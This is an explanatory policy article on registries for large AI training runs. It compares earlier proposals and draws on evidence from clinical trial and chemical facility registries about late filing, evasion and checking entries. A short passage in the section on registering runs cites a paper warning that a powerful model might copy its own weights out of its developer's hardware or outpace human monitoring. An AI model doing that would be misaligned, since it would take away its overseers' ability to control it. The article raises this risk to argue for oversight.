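# Registering large AI training runs: evidence from other registries, what to record, and how to check it

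## What a training-run registry is, and why it is proposed as a minimum

A training-run registry is an official list in which AI developers must enter each very large computation they use to build an AI model. The developer tells a government that the computation is taking place, who is responsible for it and how big it is, but does not need the government's permission. Legal scholars and AI policy researchers have proposed registries of this general kind since at least 2023, mostly as a minimum requirement, light enough to adopt early, that governments can later build on with stricter ones.

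### Training runs and their size

An AI model of the sort behind ChatGPT consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that determine what output the model gives for a given input. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers or substantially changes them. In the simplest case, the weights start out random. The developer's software feeds in a batch of text, measures how far the model's prediction of the next fragment is from the real one, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats these steps for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning on scored tasks, and can substantially change what the model can do.

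The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of FLOP it takes. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, whose text is in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, counts the standard step of multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. On that convention each weight costs about two FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word) when the model makes its guess and about four more when the software computes the correction, which gives a common rule of thumb:

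training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second. The Commerce proposal would also have required developers to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic, it takes about five weeks, so a run of the size that worries lawmakers can begin and end between two quarterly reports.

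### Why a government may not know

From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Both use a lot of electricity, and the product of training is a file. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, observed that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about these models, and that the companies could only guess what their rivals were building. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a worst case in which a catastrophically dangerous model could be trained and released without any official knowing it existed.

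US law on AI has changed since 2023, but most of the changes do not address individual training runs. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these laws. New York opened a registration portal in November 2026, but developers register there as companies and do not register each run, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but officials had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

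### Five duties that people confuse

People often mention registration alongside four other duties that involve quite different requirements for a developer and for the state. Each has an everyday example in driving.

| Duty | Everyday example | Applied to a large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A car owner files a name, an address and the vehicle's details | The developer files specified facts; the authority may not refuse them because it dislikes the run |
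| Incident reporting | A driver tells the police about a collision that hurt someone | The developer reports a theft of weights or a loss of control after it happens |
| Audit | An inspector examines the brakes and lights | An outsider checks whether the developer's statements are true |
| Licensing | A learner must pass a test before driving alone | The developer waits for a permission that the authority may refuse, condition or withdraw |
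| Prohibition | Nobody may drive drunk | Nobody may carry out the run |

The important distinction for a registry is between registration and licensing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by how much work officials must do beforehand. A licence requires officials to review and deliberate before the activity starts. Registration is closer to a "check-the-box activity" that lets a government monitor the activity and respond when something goes wrong.

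Whether a scheme is a registration or a licence depends on whether the government judges the activity before allowing it, not on the scheme's name or penalties. US law calls pesticide approval "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it, so Guha and colleagues treat it as a licence. Anyone in the United States who agrees to act as an agent of a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days, and a wilful violation can bring five years in prison. This is still registration, because the department does not decide whether the work is a good idea.

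A single industry can have several of these duties at once. Every medical device maker that sells in the United States must register and list its products with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Only some of the riskier devices need approval before sale. Supporters of an AI registry mean roughly this when they call it a foundation. Everyone would file, and some of those who file would have heavier duties.

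### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield and colleagues proposed national registries for models at or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, in confidence, but would keep the weights and data files themselves. It would be unlawful for developers to deploy an unregistered model or for customers to use its services. Hadfield and colleagues proposed no other substantive duties "at this point", and called registration a foundational step towards licensing wherever policymakers later saw a need for it.

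Hadfield and colleagues list de-registration among the penalties for inadequate or deceptive filings, which weakens the claim that the scheme is only registration. If nobody may use an unregistered model, an office that can de-register a model can take it off the market. The scheme remains a registry only as long as the law allows de-registration for defects in the filing and not for judgments about the model.

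They also expected a registry to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, since a developer that avoided such a modest duty would attract attention from law enforcement. This depends on someone noticing the avoidance. A registry lists only developers that filed, and the ban on unregistered services applies only to models with outside users. Finding unregistered developers whose models have no outside users requires a separate source of information.

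Hadfield returned to the idea a year later in a much longer report with three co-authors, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). The report gives four reasons for a registry. Officials could track what the most advanced models can do, identify the models to which a given rule applies, base later rules on models' actual characteristics, and build up staff who understand the technology. It asks for only the information those purposes require, updated twice a year.

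The proposal deliberately leaves out licensing and mandatory standards, on the grounds that both suit mature industries, where people understand the risks and know which precautions work. In 2024, AI safety evaluations, companies' security practices and incident reporting had not reached that stage, so a licensing office would have enforced standards whose effects nobody understood well. A registry could first collect evidence about the risks and which precautions work.

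The report cites precedents from other industries, some more relevant than others. Food companies that file their name, address, food categories and contact details with the FDA are a fair comparison. The report also cites the early registration of pesticides and nuclear facilities, but officials must approve those activities before they go ahead. They therefore provide little evidence of what a registry can achieve without the power to refuse.

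### Registering the run instead of the model

Both proposals register models, and the 2024 version requires developers to file only before the public gets access. McKernon and colleagues chose this timing for practical reasons. A developer that files earlier cannot yet report the model's capabilities or how much compute fine-tuning will take. Many models never reach the public, and paperwork for each experiment would burden companies and officials. The researchers concede that a model could do harm before deployment, through theft of its weights or loss of control during testing. They think governments should in the long term have insight into development too, but judged that this would need much more government infrastructure.

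The concession now matters more than it did then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies increasingly using highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Under the 2024 design, a company that trained such a model and kept it for its own researchers would never have to register it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that, even before training is complete, a sufficiently powerful model might copy its own weights out of the company's hardware or speed up AI research beyond what people can monitor.

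If a registry lists training runs, companies can file before the computation starts or while it is under way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As risks rose, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually their approval. Requiring approval would turn registration into licensing, so the proposal also shows how few steps can separate the two.

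Registering runs rather than models also changes what the list contains, adding abandoned runs and runs whose models stay inside the company. An entry made before a run can give the planned compute, location and expected dates, but capabilities have to be added later. Because a run uses particular chips in a particular building for a certain time, an inspector could in principle compare the entry with what happened there. Capabilities are harder to establish, since test results depend on the tester's skill. One means of enforcement would be weaker, because requiring customers to use only registered models has no effect on a model without customers.

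Deciding what counts as one run is also difficult. McKernon and colleagues count eight models in the GPT-3 family when OpenAI published it and at least fifty by 2024. If every later change to the weights counted as a new run, the registry would fill with trivial entries, but if no later change counted, a developer could register a modest first phase and do the consequential work in post-training. Avoiding both problems depends largely on the compute threshold (the amount of training compute above which a run must be registered) and on whether later phases count towards it.

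### The claim behind the word "minimum"

A registry is a floor in the sense that the same government can add further duties to it. US politicians now use the word in another sense. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), meaning that individual states could pass stronger laws.

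In 2023 the alternative to a registry was effectively nothing, but by December 2026 Congress had much stronger options before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, including the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, regards the unpublished White House framework as effectively a licensing system. A registry could still fill gaps in these measures. A release licence would miss a run that never leads to a release. On-site evaluators might make a separate registry redundant at the companies where they work, but they can't help with a company to which nobody thought to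 send them. Interest in the development stage is also growing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models.

The case for starting with a registry rests on the testable claim that it costs little and gives the state the knowledge it will need to make later rules.

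Guha and colleagues doubt that the burden is small. An agency can easily receive a form, but checking whether it is true may take an in-depth audit, which the agency may have neither the legal power nor the staff to carry out. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, also co-wrote this more sceptical article. Guha and colleagues still see registration as useful groundwork, because incident reports are of little help if officials cannot tell which ones concern the same model. In a policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), they favour incident reporting and audits under government oversight as ways for officials to learn about risks without a drastic increase in capacity.

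The knowledge a registry provides depends on its accuracy (whether its entries are true) and its completeness (whether it includes every run that belongs in it), which are easy to confuse. A registry that only conscientious companies use could be accurate and still miss an important run.

A registry raises two opposing worries. The first is that it will lead to excessive regulation. McKernon and colleagues say this is not their aim, but their list of things a registry could support includes licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and mandatory off switches. The second is that a list of unchecked entries will falsely assure people that someone is overseeing large training runs.

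No AI registry is old enough to decide between these views, but clinical trials, chemical facilities, radio spectrum and aircraft have had registries for long enough to leave a record. Four questions can be put to each of them:

- Who filed, and how promptly?
- Who evaded the duty, and by what route?
- Did anyone check the entries against the world?
- What stronger oversight followed, and did it grow out of the registry's own records or out of some disaster that the registry had missed?

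## Clinical trial registries: deadlines, late results and changed outcomes

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, usually by giving it to some of them and a placebo or an older treatment to the rest. Like a large training run, a trial is expensive and has a definite start, and outsiders may never hear of it if it ends badly. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Anyone can download all its entries, so researchers have measured who files, how late they file, and whether their entries match what they later publish.

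### Why the entry has to come first

A trial's sponsor, the organisation that starts and controls it, can choose not to disclose the trial if it dislikes the result. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*).

A sponsor can also publish the trial but change what counts as success. Most trials have a primary outcome, the measure that the designers choose in advance as the main test (deaths within five years, say), and a number of secondary outcomes. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If the researchers record twenty independent measures, the chance that at least one of them looks like a success is

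1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Outcomes in real trials are correlated, so the true figure is usually lower. But a sponsor that can choose its primary outcome after seeing the data will still often have a positive result to report.

Filing before the trial begins makes it harder to hide the trial or switch its primary outcome, because the sponsor has to disclose both before knowing the results. A late entry gives much weaker protection, even if it is accurate. *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy* reports a surgical trial that got ethical approval in October 2024 but was not submitted to the registry until December 2025. The paper states that no outcomes were changed after enrolment began. That may well be true, but the registry can't confirm it, and a doubtful reader would need to see the protocol that the ethics committee approved.

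### From a patients' directory to a legal duty

Congress ordered the registry in 1997, mainly so that people with serious or life-threatening diseases could find experimental treatments. The law covered trials of drugs for those diseases and set no specific penalty for sponsors that failed to register. Sim and Detmer wrote in 2005 that compliance with registration laws had been incomplete.

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005 researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling anyone, a condition that *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* (2012) also describes. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

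Deborah Zarin, who then ran ClinicalTrials.gov, and two colleagues counted the entries before and after that deadline. The total rose from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, a 73% increase in under five months, with no change in federal law. Much of the increase came from trials that were already under way. *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial*, for example, reports a trial that was registered on 7 September 2005, six days before the deadline, although its first ethics approval dated from August 2003. The editors had shown that they could get trials registered, but an entry made two years into a trial does little to prevent selective reporting.

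Congress greatly broadened the duty in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Sponsors must register most drug and medical device trials beyond the earliest stage within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must then post results within a year of the primary completion date, when the last participant is measured for the primary outcome. The Act gives sponsors three weeks longer to register than the editors do, but it requires them to post results even if no journal publishes them.

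For years people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. Regulations in force since January 2017 settled most of this disagreement. They also extended the duty to report results to trials of products that the FDA had not approved, and required sponsors to submit their protocols and statistical plans with their results. In February 2020 a federal court extended coverage again, to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021).

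Zarin (2016) called these requirements a "floor", meaning that sponsors could report more trials, in more detail, and sooner. By July 2024 the registry held over 500,000 studies, most of which the law did not cover (*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, 2025). Journals' conditions for publication probably explain many of these additional registrations.

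### Who files, and how late

Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were probably covered by the Act. They used an algorithm to select the trials because the registry did not yet record everything needed to tell which ones the Act covered. Sponsors had posted results within twelve months of the trial's end for only 13.4% of them, and by September 2013 for 38.3%.

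The algorithm included too many trials. The researchers examined a sample by hand and estimated that about 45% of the industry-funded trials did not have to report. Industry funded roughly two-thirds of the total, so about three in ten of all the trials should not have been counted. Even if none of those had reported, removing them would raise the on-time figure only to about 19%, which is still poor compliance.

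The 2017 rule made a better count possible because sponsors now had to fill in the fields that determine whether a trial is covered. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the registry in September 2019 and applied the rule's criteria to all 316,342 entries. They excluded trials with an official extension and resolved ambiguous data in the sponsor's favor. That left 4,209 trials due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and for 63.8% when late results are included. The monthly on-time rate had stopped improving by July 2018.

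Sixteen months after that download, DeVito and Goldacre (2021) repeated the exercise in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* and also checked whether trials were registered on time. Under the same law, sponsors had registered 88.4% of 27,645 covered trials on time but had posted results on time for 39.5% of the 8,863 that were due to report.

Part of the reason must be effort, since describing a planned trial takes much less work than tabulating its results. Incentives probably matter too. Researchers who skip registration may be unable to publish in a leading journal, whereas those who never post results usually lose nothing. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a short notice at the start of a training run looks more like registering a trial, which sponsors mostly did, than like reporting its results.

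However, DeVito and Goldacre could count only trials that somebody eventually registered, so the 88.4% leaves out trials that were never registered. Measuring how many are missing requires a separate list of trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) starts from the trials behind the FDA's approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had registered 65 of the 101 such trials from before the 2007 Act applied. They registered and posted results for all 41 from afterwards. This is the best compliance in any of these studies, but the companies wanted FDA approval, so it is weak evidence about trials that nobody planned to show to a regulator.

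Compliance also depends heavily on the sponsor. In the 2021 data, sponsors with nearly a thousand or more registered trials posted results on time for 66.5% of the trials due, compared with 19.4% for sponsors with eleven or fewer. In the 2020 study, trials run by the US government had the lowest on-time rate of any group, at 31.4%. Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug centre when he wrote *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, says large companies do better than university hospitals because the companies have established regulatory departments. Frontier developers can afford such departments, but each would file only a handful of entries a year and so would get less practice.

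The newest official figure suggests slow progress at best. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered and past their deadline had no results in the registry. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. The comparison with earlier counts is therefore rough.

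| Count | Trials due | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, trials ending 2008–2012 | 13,327 (too many) | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| DeVito and Goldacre, January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| FDA, announced April 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70.4% |

Compliance has been no better in Europe. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that a study published that year found half of all medicine trials there in breach of a new transparency law. The European regulator promised action in July, after twenty health groups complained.

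### Eight notices and no fines

When a sponsor breaks the American law, the FDA in practice starts with a private warning, called a pre-notice. If the sponsor still does not comply, the agency can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the violation. Daily fines can begin only after that. The maximum in 2026 was $15,107 a day, according to *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

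The agency has hardly used these powers. It issued its first public notice in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the Act. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, another law firm's briefing, reports that by spring 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices and eight notices and had fined nobody. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions still listed eight notices and no penalties. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two further noncompliance letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

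Critics often cite the fines that the government has forgone. DeVito and colleagues put them at over $4 billion by September 2019. *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, by the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), gives $62 billion. These sums are somewhat artificial, because the daily fines start only after a notice, and the FDA never sent the thousands of notices that such totals would need. They do show that the maximum fine is a poor guide to the actual penalty for breaking the law.

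The weak enforcement was deliberate. An FDA official told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance without legal action and would concentrate on the riskier trials. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, when UAEM petitioned for tougher measures, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines, citing its discretion. A regulator with limited staff can reasonably prefer to assign them to unsafe drugs. But sponsors can also see the enforcement record, and a small sponsor that estimates its chance of being fined will put it at roughly zero.

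There is some evidence that even mild enforcement works. The first public notice went to Acceleron Pharma, which submitted its missing results the next day. In the following week, sponsors posted results for 91 trials, the highest weekly total until then, according to an analysis published by TranspariMED, a campaign for trial transparency. The weekly total stayed at 70 or more for about a month. A single surge after one notice is weak evidence, but it is consistent with sponsors having had the results ready and waiting for a reason to post them.

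Much of the pressure to report results has since come from outside the government. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance itself. UAEM used the tracker's data to write to 39 sponsors with poor records. *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), the group's report, found that these sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The letters may not have caused the rise, since there was no comparison group and sponsors picked for poor records tend to improve a little anyway. On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent its own reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials.

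### Late, vague and altered entries

Most sponsors can get around the law without openly defying it, most simply by registering late. In the 2021 data, half of the late registrations were more than 111 days overdue. A drug trial may still have years to go at that point, but a five-week training run like the one described earlier would have finished long before then.

Some filers leave entries vague or blank. Zarin and her colleagues found in 2005 that four drug companies had been entering a nonspecific description instead of the drug's name. Of the 2,670 studies that industry registered between May and October of that year, 24% had a blank primary outcome field, and many of the other entries were too vague to hold the filer to a specific outcome. "Quality of life", for instance, could refer to any of several questionnaires, given at any date.

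Others do not keep their registry entries up to date. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites work by Jones and colleagues, who found that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. Sponsors are supposed to check their entries every year, but DeVito and Goldacre found that they had done so on time for only 75.6% of the trials concerned.

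Outcome switching is the most serious of these problems and the one the registry exposes best. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated earlier versions of each entry, so the old primary outcome stays public after a sponsor rewrites it. Anyone can compare the version from before the trial began with the published paper, without a subpoena or the sponsor's help.

In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked whether published trials reported the outcomes they had promised. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks and compared each paper with the pre-trial protocol or, where they could not get one, the registry entry. They accepted changes that the paper declared. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the promised primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes each. The team sent the journals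 letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Some editors replied that registry entries were too unreliable to judge a paper against. A mismatch can indeed come from a careless entry as well as a dishonest paper. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between registry and journal results in 74% of the late-stage trials they examined, and a discrepancy alone does not show which version is wrong. But the sponsor writes the entry and is legally responsible for it, so a careless entry is also a failure. It is more worrying that these journals required registration and still printed papers that departed from it. The dated entries made switched outcomes detectable, but someone had to compare them with the papers.

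### Fewer successes in heart trials

If registration stops sponsors from choosing their outcomes afterwards, successful trials should become rarer. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin tested this in 2015 with 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

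Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one. This supports the explanation that the success rate fell sharply because researchers had to register their primary outcome in advance.

The study is a before-and-after comparison of a few dozen trials, with no group of similar trials that stayed unregistered. Over the same decades, ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and journals tightened their reporting standards. Researchers may also have tested the most promising drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether industry funding or a shift away from placebo comparisons could account for the drop and found that neither did, but they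 could not rule out every other explanation. Large heart trials also take years, so any published soon after 2000 must have begun before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but the study can't show how much.

### What the registry led to

The registry began as a directory for patients, but sponsors later had a general duty to register trials, then to post results, and then to hand over protocols as well. Scandals drove much of this expansion. A lawsuit brought the paroxetine results to public attention at a time when the registry did not hold results. The registry's records mattered more later, when outsiders used them to show how many sponsors were breaking the law and the FDA used them to decide which sponsors to remind.

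The United States licensed drugs before it had a trial registry. Companies have had to prove to the FDA that a new drug works since 1962, and they must submit plans for testing an unapproved drug in people before they start, which gives the agency a chance to stop the trial. ClinicalTrials.gov was added later, to what was already one of the country's most heavily licensed industries. It is therefore poor evidence that a registry grows into stronger regulation, though it is good evidence of how filers behave.

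The older system of drug approval also supports the newer trial registry. McDermott notes that a company applying to sell a drug must certify that it has complied with the registry's requirements. This may help explain the perfect record that Zou and colleagues found. If a training-run registry were introduced before any AI licence, there would be no licence application in which to require such a certification.

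## Chemical facility registries: inventories, thresholds and missing sites

Unregistered chemical sites are easier to find than unregistered clinical trials, which researchers can seldom count, because a warehouse full of fertiliser stays in one place and several American agencies keep separate lists of such sites. In 2013, the year a fertiliser store in Texas exploded, officials compared two of those lists and found over a thousand sites that had not filed with one agency as required.

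### Four American registries

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people living nearby. The US Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created two registries.

One registry is a set of local inventories. A site that holds at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of almost any hazardous chemical must file a form each year with a state commission, a local planning committee and the fire department. The form names the chemical, describes where and how the firm stores it, and gives a range for the largest amount on site during the previous year. For 355 "extremely hazardous substances", the threshold is 500 pounds or less, and the committee must write an emergency plan covering sites that hold at least a set amount of them.

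The other is the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers pollution instead of stored chemicals. Factories that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways, must report how much of it they released into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, which come from more than 21,000 facilities, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

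The EPA added a third registry in 1996, the Risk Management Program. Sites with enough of certain toxic or flammable substances must send the EPA a plan at least every five years. They must also work out what their worst accident would do and run a prevention programme.

The fourth, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), dates from 2007 and belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. It concerns theft and deliberate attack. Any site with more than a set quantity of one of 322 chemicals had to complete an online form called the Top-Screen, listing its location, chemicals and amounts. The department used the answers to sort sites by risk. For most sites the process ended there, so CFATS was only a registry. Sites rated high-risk had to assess their weaknesses and write a security plan, which the department approved only after an inspection, so for them CFATS was closer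 to a licence. By 2015 about 37,000 sites had filed and the department rated about 2,900 of them high-risk, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, a small town in Texas. Around twenty minutes after the first report, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. It also damaged or destroyed nearly 200 homes, three schools, a nursing home and an apartment complex.

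The West Fertilizer Company stored anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas, in pressurised tanks. It also kept ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser that can explode in a fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) reconstructs what the firm had told each agency, nearly all of which concerned the ammonia.

| Filing before the explosion | Anhydrous ammonia | Ammonium nitrate |
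|---|---|---|
| Local inventory (state, county committee, fire department) | Every year from 2000 to 2012 | Only in the report for 2012 |
| Risk Management Program (EPA) | 1999, 2006 and 2011 | Not on the EPA's list |
| Top-Screen (Homeland Security) | Nothing | Nothing |

The firm seems to have been unaware of the rules rather than hiding. It failed to renew its EPA filing when it changed owners in 2004. After the EPA cited it in 2006, it filed and hired an insurance company to write a proper plan. The Safety Board concluded that the owners generally complied once told about a rule. A frontier developer with a legal department could hardly claim the same ignorance, so West is better evidence about small, obscure operators than about large ones.

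The plan was of little use against what happened, because the 2011 version named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as the main hazards, but not fire or explosion. The EPA had no power under this programme to ask about the ammonium nitrate, because the chemical was not on the programme's list.

The local inventory did include the firm's ammonium nitrate. The firm reported 270 tons to the state in 2012, according to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014). The Safety Board estimates that 40 to 60 tons were there on the night of the fire, but both figures may be right, since firms report the year's maximum. Yet the county's emergency plan omitted the firm. County and state officials believed it was exempt because the law excuses retailers from reporting fertiliser they hold for sale to the final customer.

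They had misread the exemption. It never applied to emergency planning for the ammonia, and the EPA held that it did not cover chemicals that a retailer blends into fertiliser, as this firm did. Some of the firm's own workers did not know that the ammonium nitrate could explode. Because there was no plan for a fire at the warehouse, nobody ordered an immediate evacuation, which the Safety Board thinks would probably have reduced the number of deaths. A state registry already had an entry for the chemical, but it made no difference, though accounts of West focus mostly on the missing Top-Screen.

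Officials disagree about whether the firm had to file a Top-Screen for its ammonium nitrate. The Safety Board says it did, since it held up to 120,000 pounds and the threshold was 2,000. Homeland Security officials told GAO they were not certain. The threshold for this kind of fertiliser applies only to what is in transport containers, such as bags and tank cars, so a loose heap in a wooden bin might not have counted. The department never visited the site to learn how the firm had kept it. The firm's position is worse on ammonia, which Homeland Security also listed, because the threshold was 10,000 pounds and the firm had 34,000. After the explosion the department told the firm it was in breach, the firm filed, and the department issued no citation.

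An earlier filing would have given the firm some chance of a useful visit from Homeland Security, though probably a small one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests that a visit might have drawn attention to how the firm stored its fertiliser, but the department's inspectors mainly visited sites it had rated high-risk, and they came to look at security.

### Comparing the lists

After the explosion, GAO tried to find out how many US sites held ammonium nitrate but could not. For Texas, it compared three sources: the local inventories, a state register of firms that planned to make, store or sell the chemical, and Homeland Security's Top-Screens. Together they listed 189 sites, of which 17 were in all three sources and 139 were in only one.

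Much of this disagreement is legitimate, because each list has its own thresholds and exemptions. For example, farmers can be exempt from both the local inventories and the Top-Screen. Homeland Security made its own comparison with the Texas data and wrote to 106 sites that might have failed to file. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough idea of how many sites are on neither. In Alabama, GAO found 57 sites in the state's inventory and 71 in Homeland Security's records, with 37 in both. So 37 of the state's 57 sites, or 65%, had also filed with Homeland Security. If the same share of all sites had done so, the total would be

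57 × 71 ÷ 37 ≈ 109

which is 18 more than the 91 sites on at least one list. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that both lists are meant to cover the same sites, and that a firm on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Neither assumption holds well here. Conscientious firms tend to file everywhere, which makes the estimate too low, while differing criteria reduce the overlap and make it too high. The figure of 109 is therefore only an illustration, but the method is cheap, and one list alone gives no estimate at all.

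The largest comparison was national. In 2013 Homeland Security checked its Top-Screens against the EPA's records and notified about 3,300 sites that appeared to have missed the duty. GAO reported what came back:

| Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|
| Had already filed a Top-Screen | 1,571 |
| Had to file one as a result | 1,056 |
| Said the duty did not apply to them | 361 |
| Had not filed for other reasons, such as closure or no reply | 374 |

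Nearly half the letters were false alarms, partly because the two agencies recorded sites differently and staff had to match them by hand in spreadsheets. Of the 1,056 new filers, Homeland Security had rated 24 high-risk by April 2015 and was still assessing 44 other sites.

Department officials thought this a poor return and began to reconsider the method. But it could also be considered a success, since it found two dozen high-risk sites that had been missing for up to six years. The 1,056 late filers equal only about 3% of the 37,000 sites that had filed by 2015, which suggests that the registry was fairly complete. However, the comparison could find only sites that the EPA knew about, and the EPA's list did not include ammonium nitrate, so it would have missed any site that stored only that chemical.

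Agencies had trouble getting lists of facilities from one another. Homeland Security asked all 50 states for theirs, and 14 responded. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, said that it would have trouble targeting inspections at ammonium nitrate sites because it did not know where they were. Homeland Security had a list of more than 1,300 such sites but did not share it, although its officials told GAO that they knew of no rule against doing so. An AI registry would need similar access to chip, power and cloud records, preferably agreed in advance.

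### Wrong distances and suspicious digits

Firms that file can still report false information. Sites with toxic chemicals had to report a "distance of concern" in the Top-Screen, which was how far from the site a poisonous cloud could seriously injure or kill people. The department used this distance to estimate deaths from an attack, and so to decide whether a site was high-risk.

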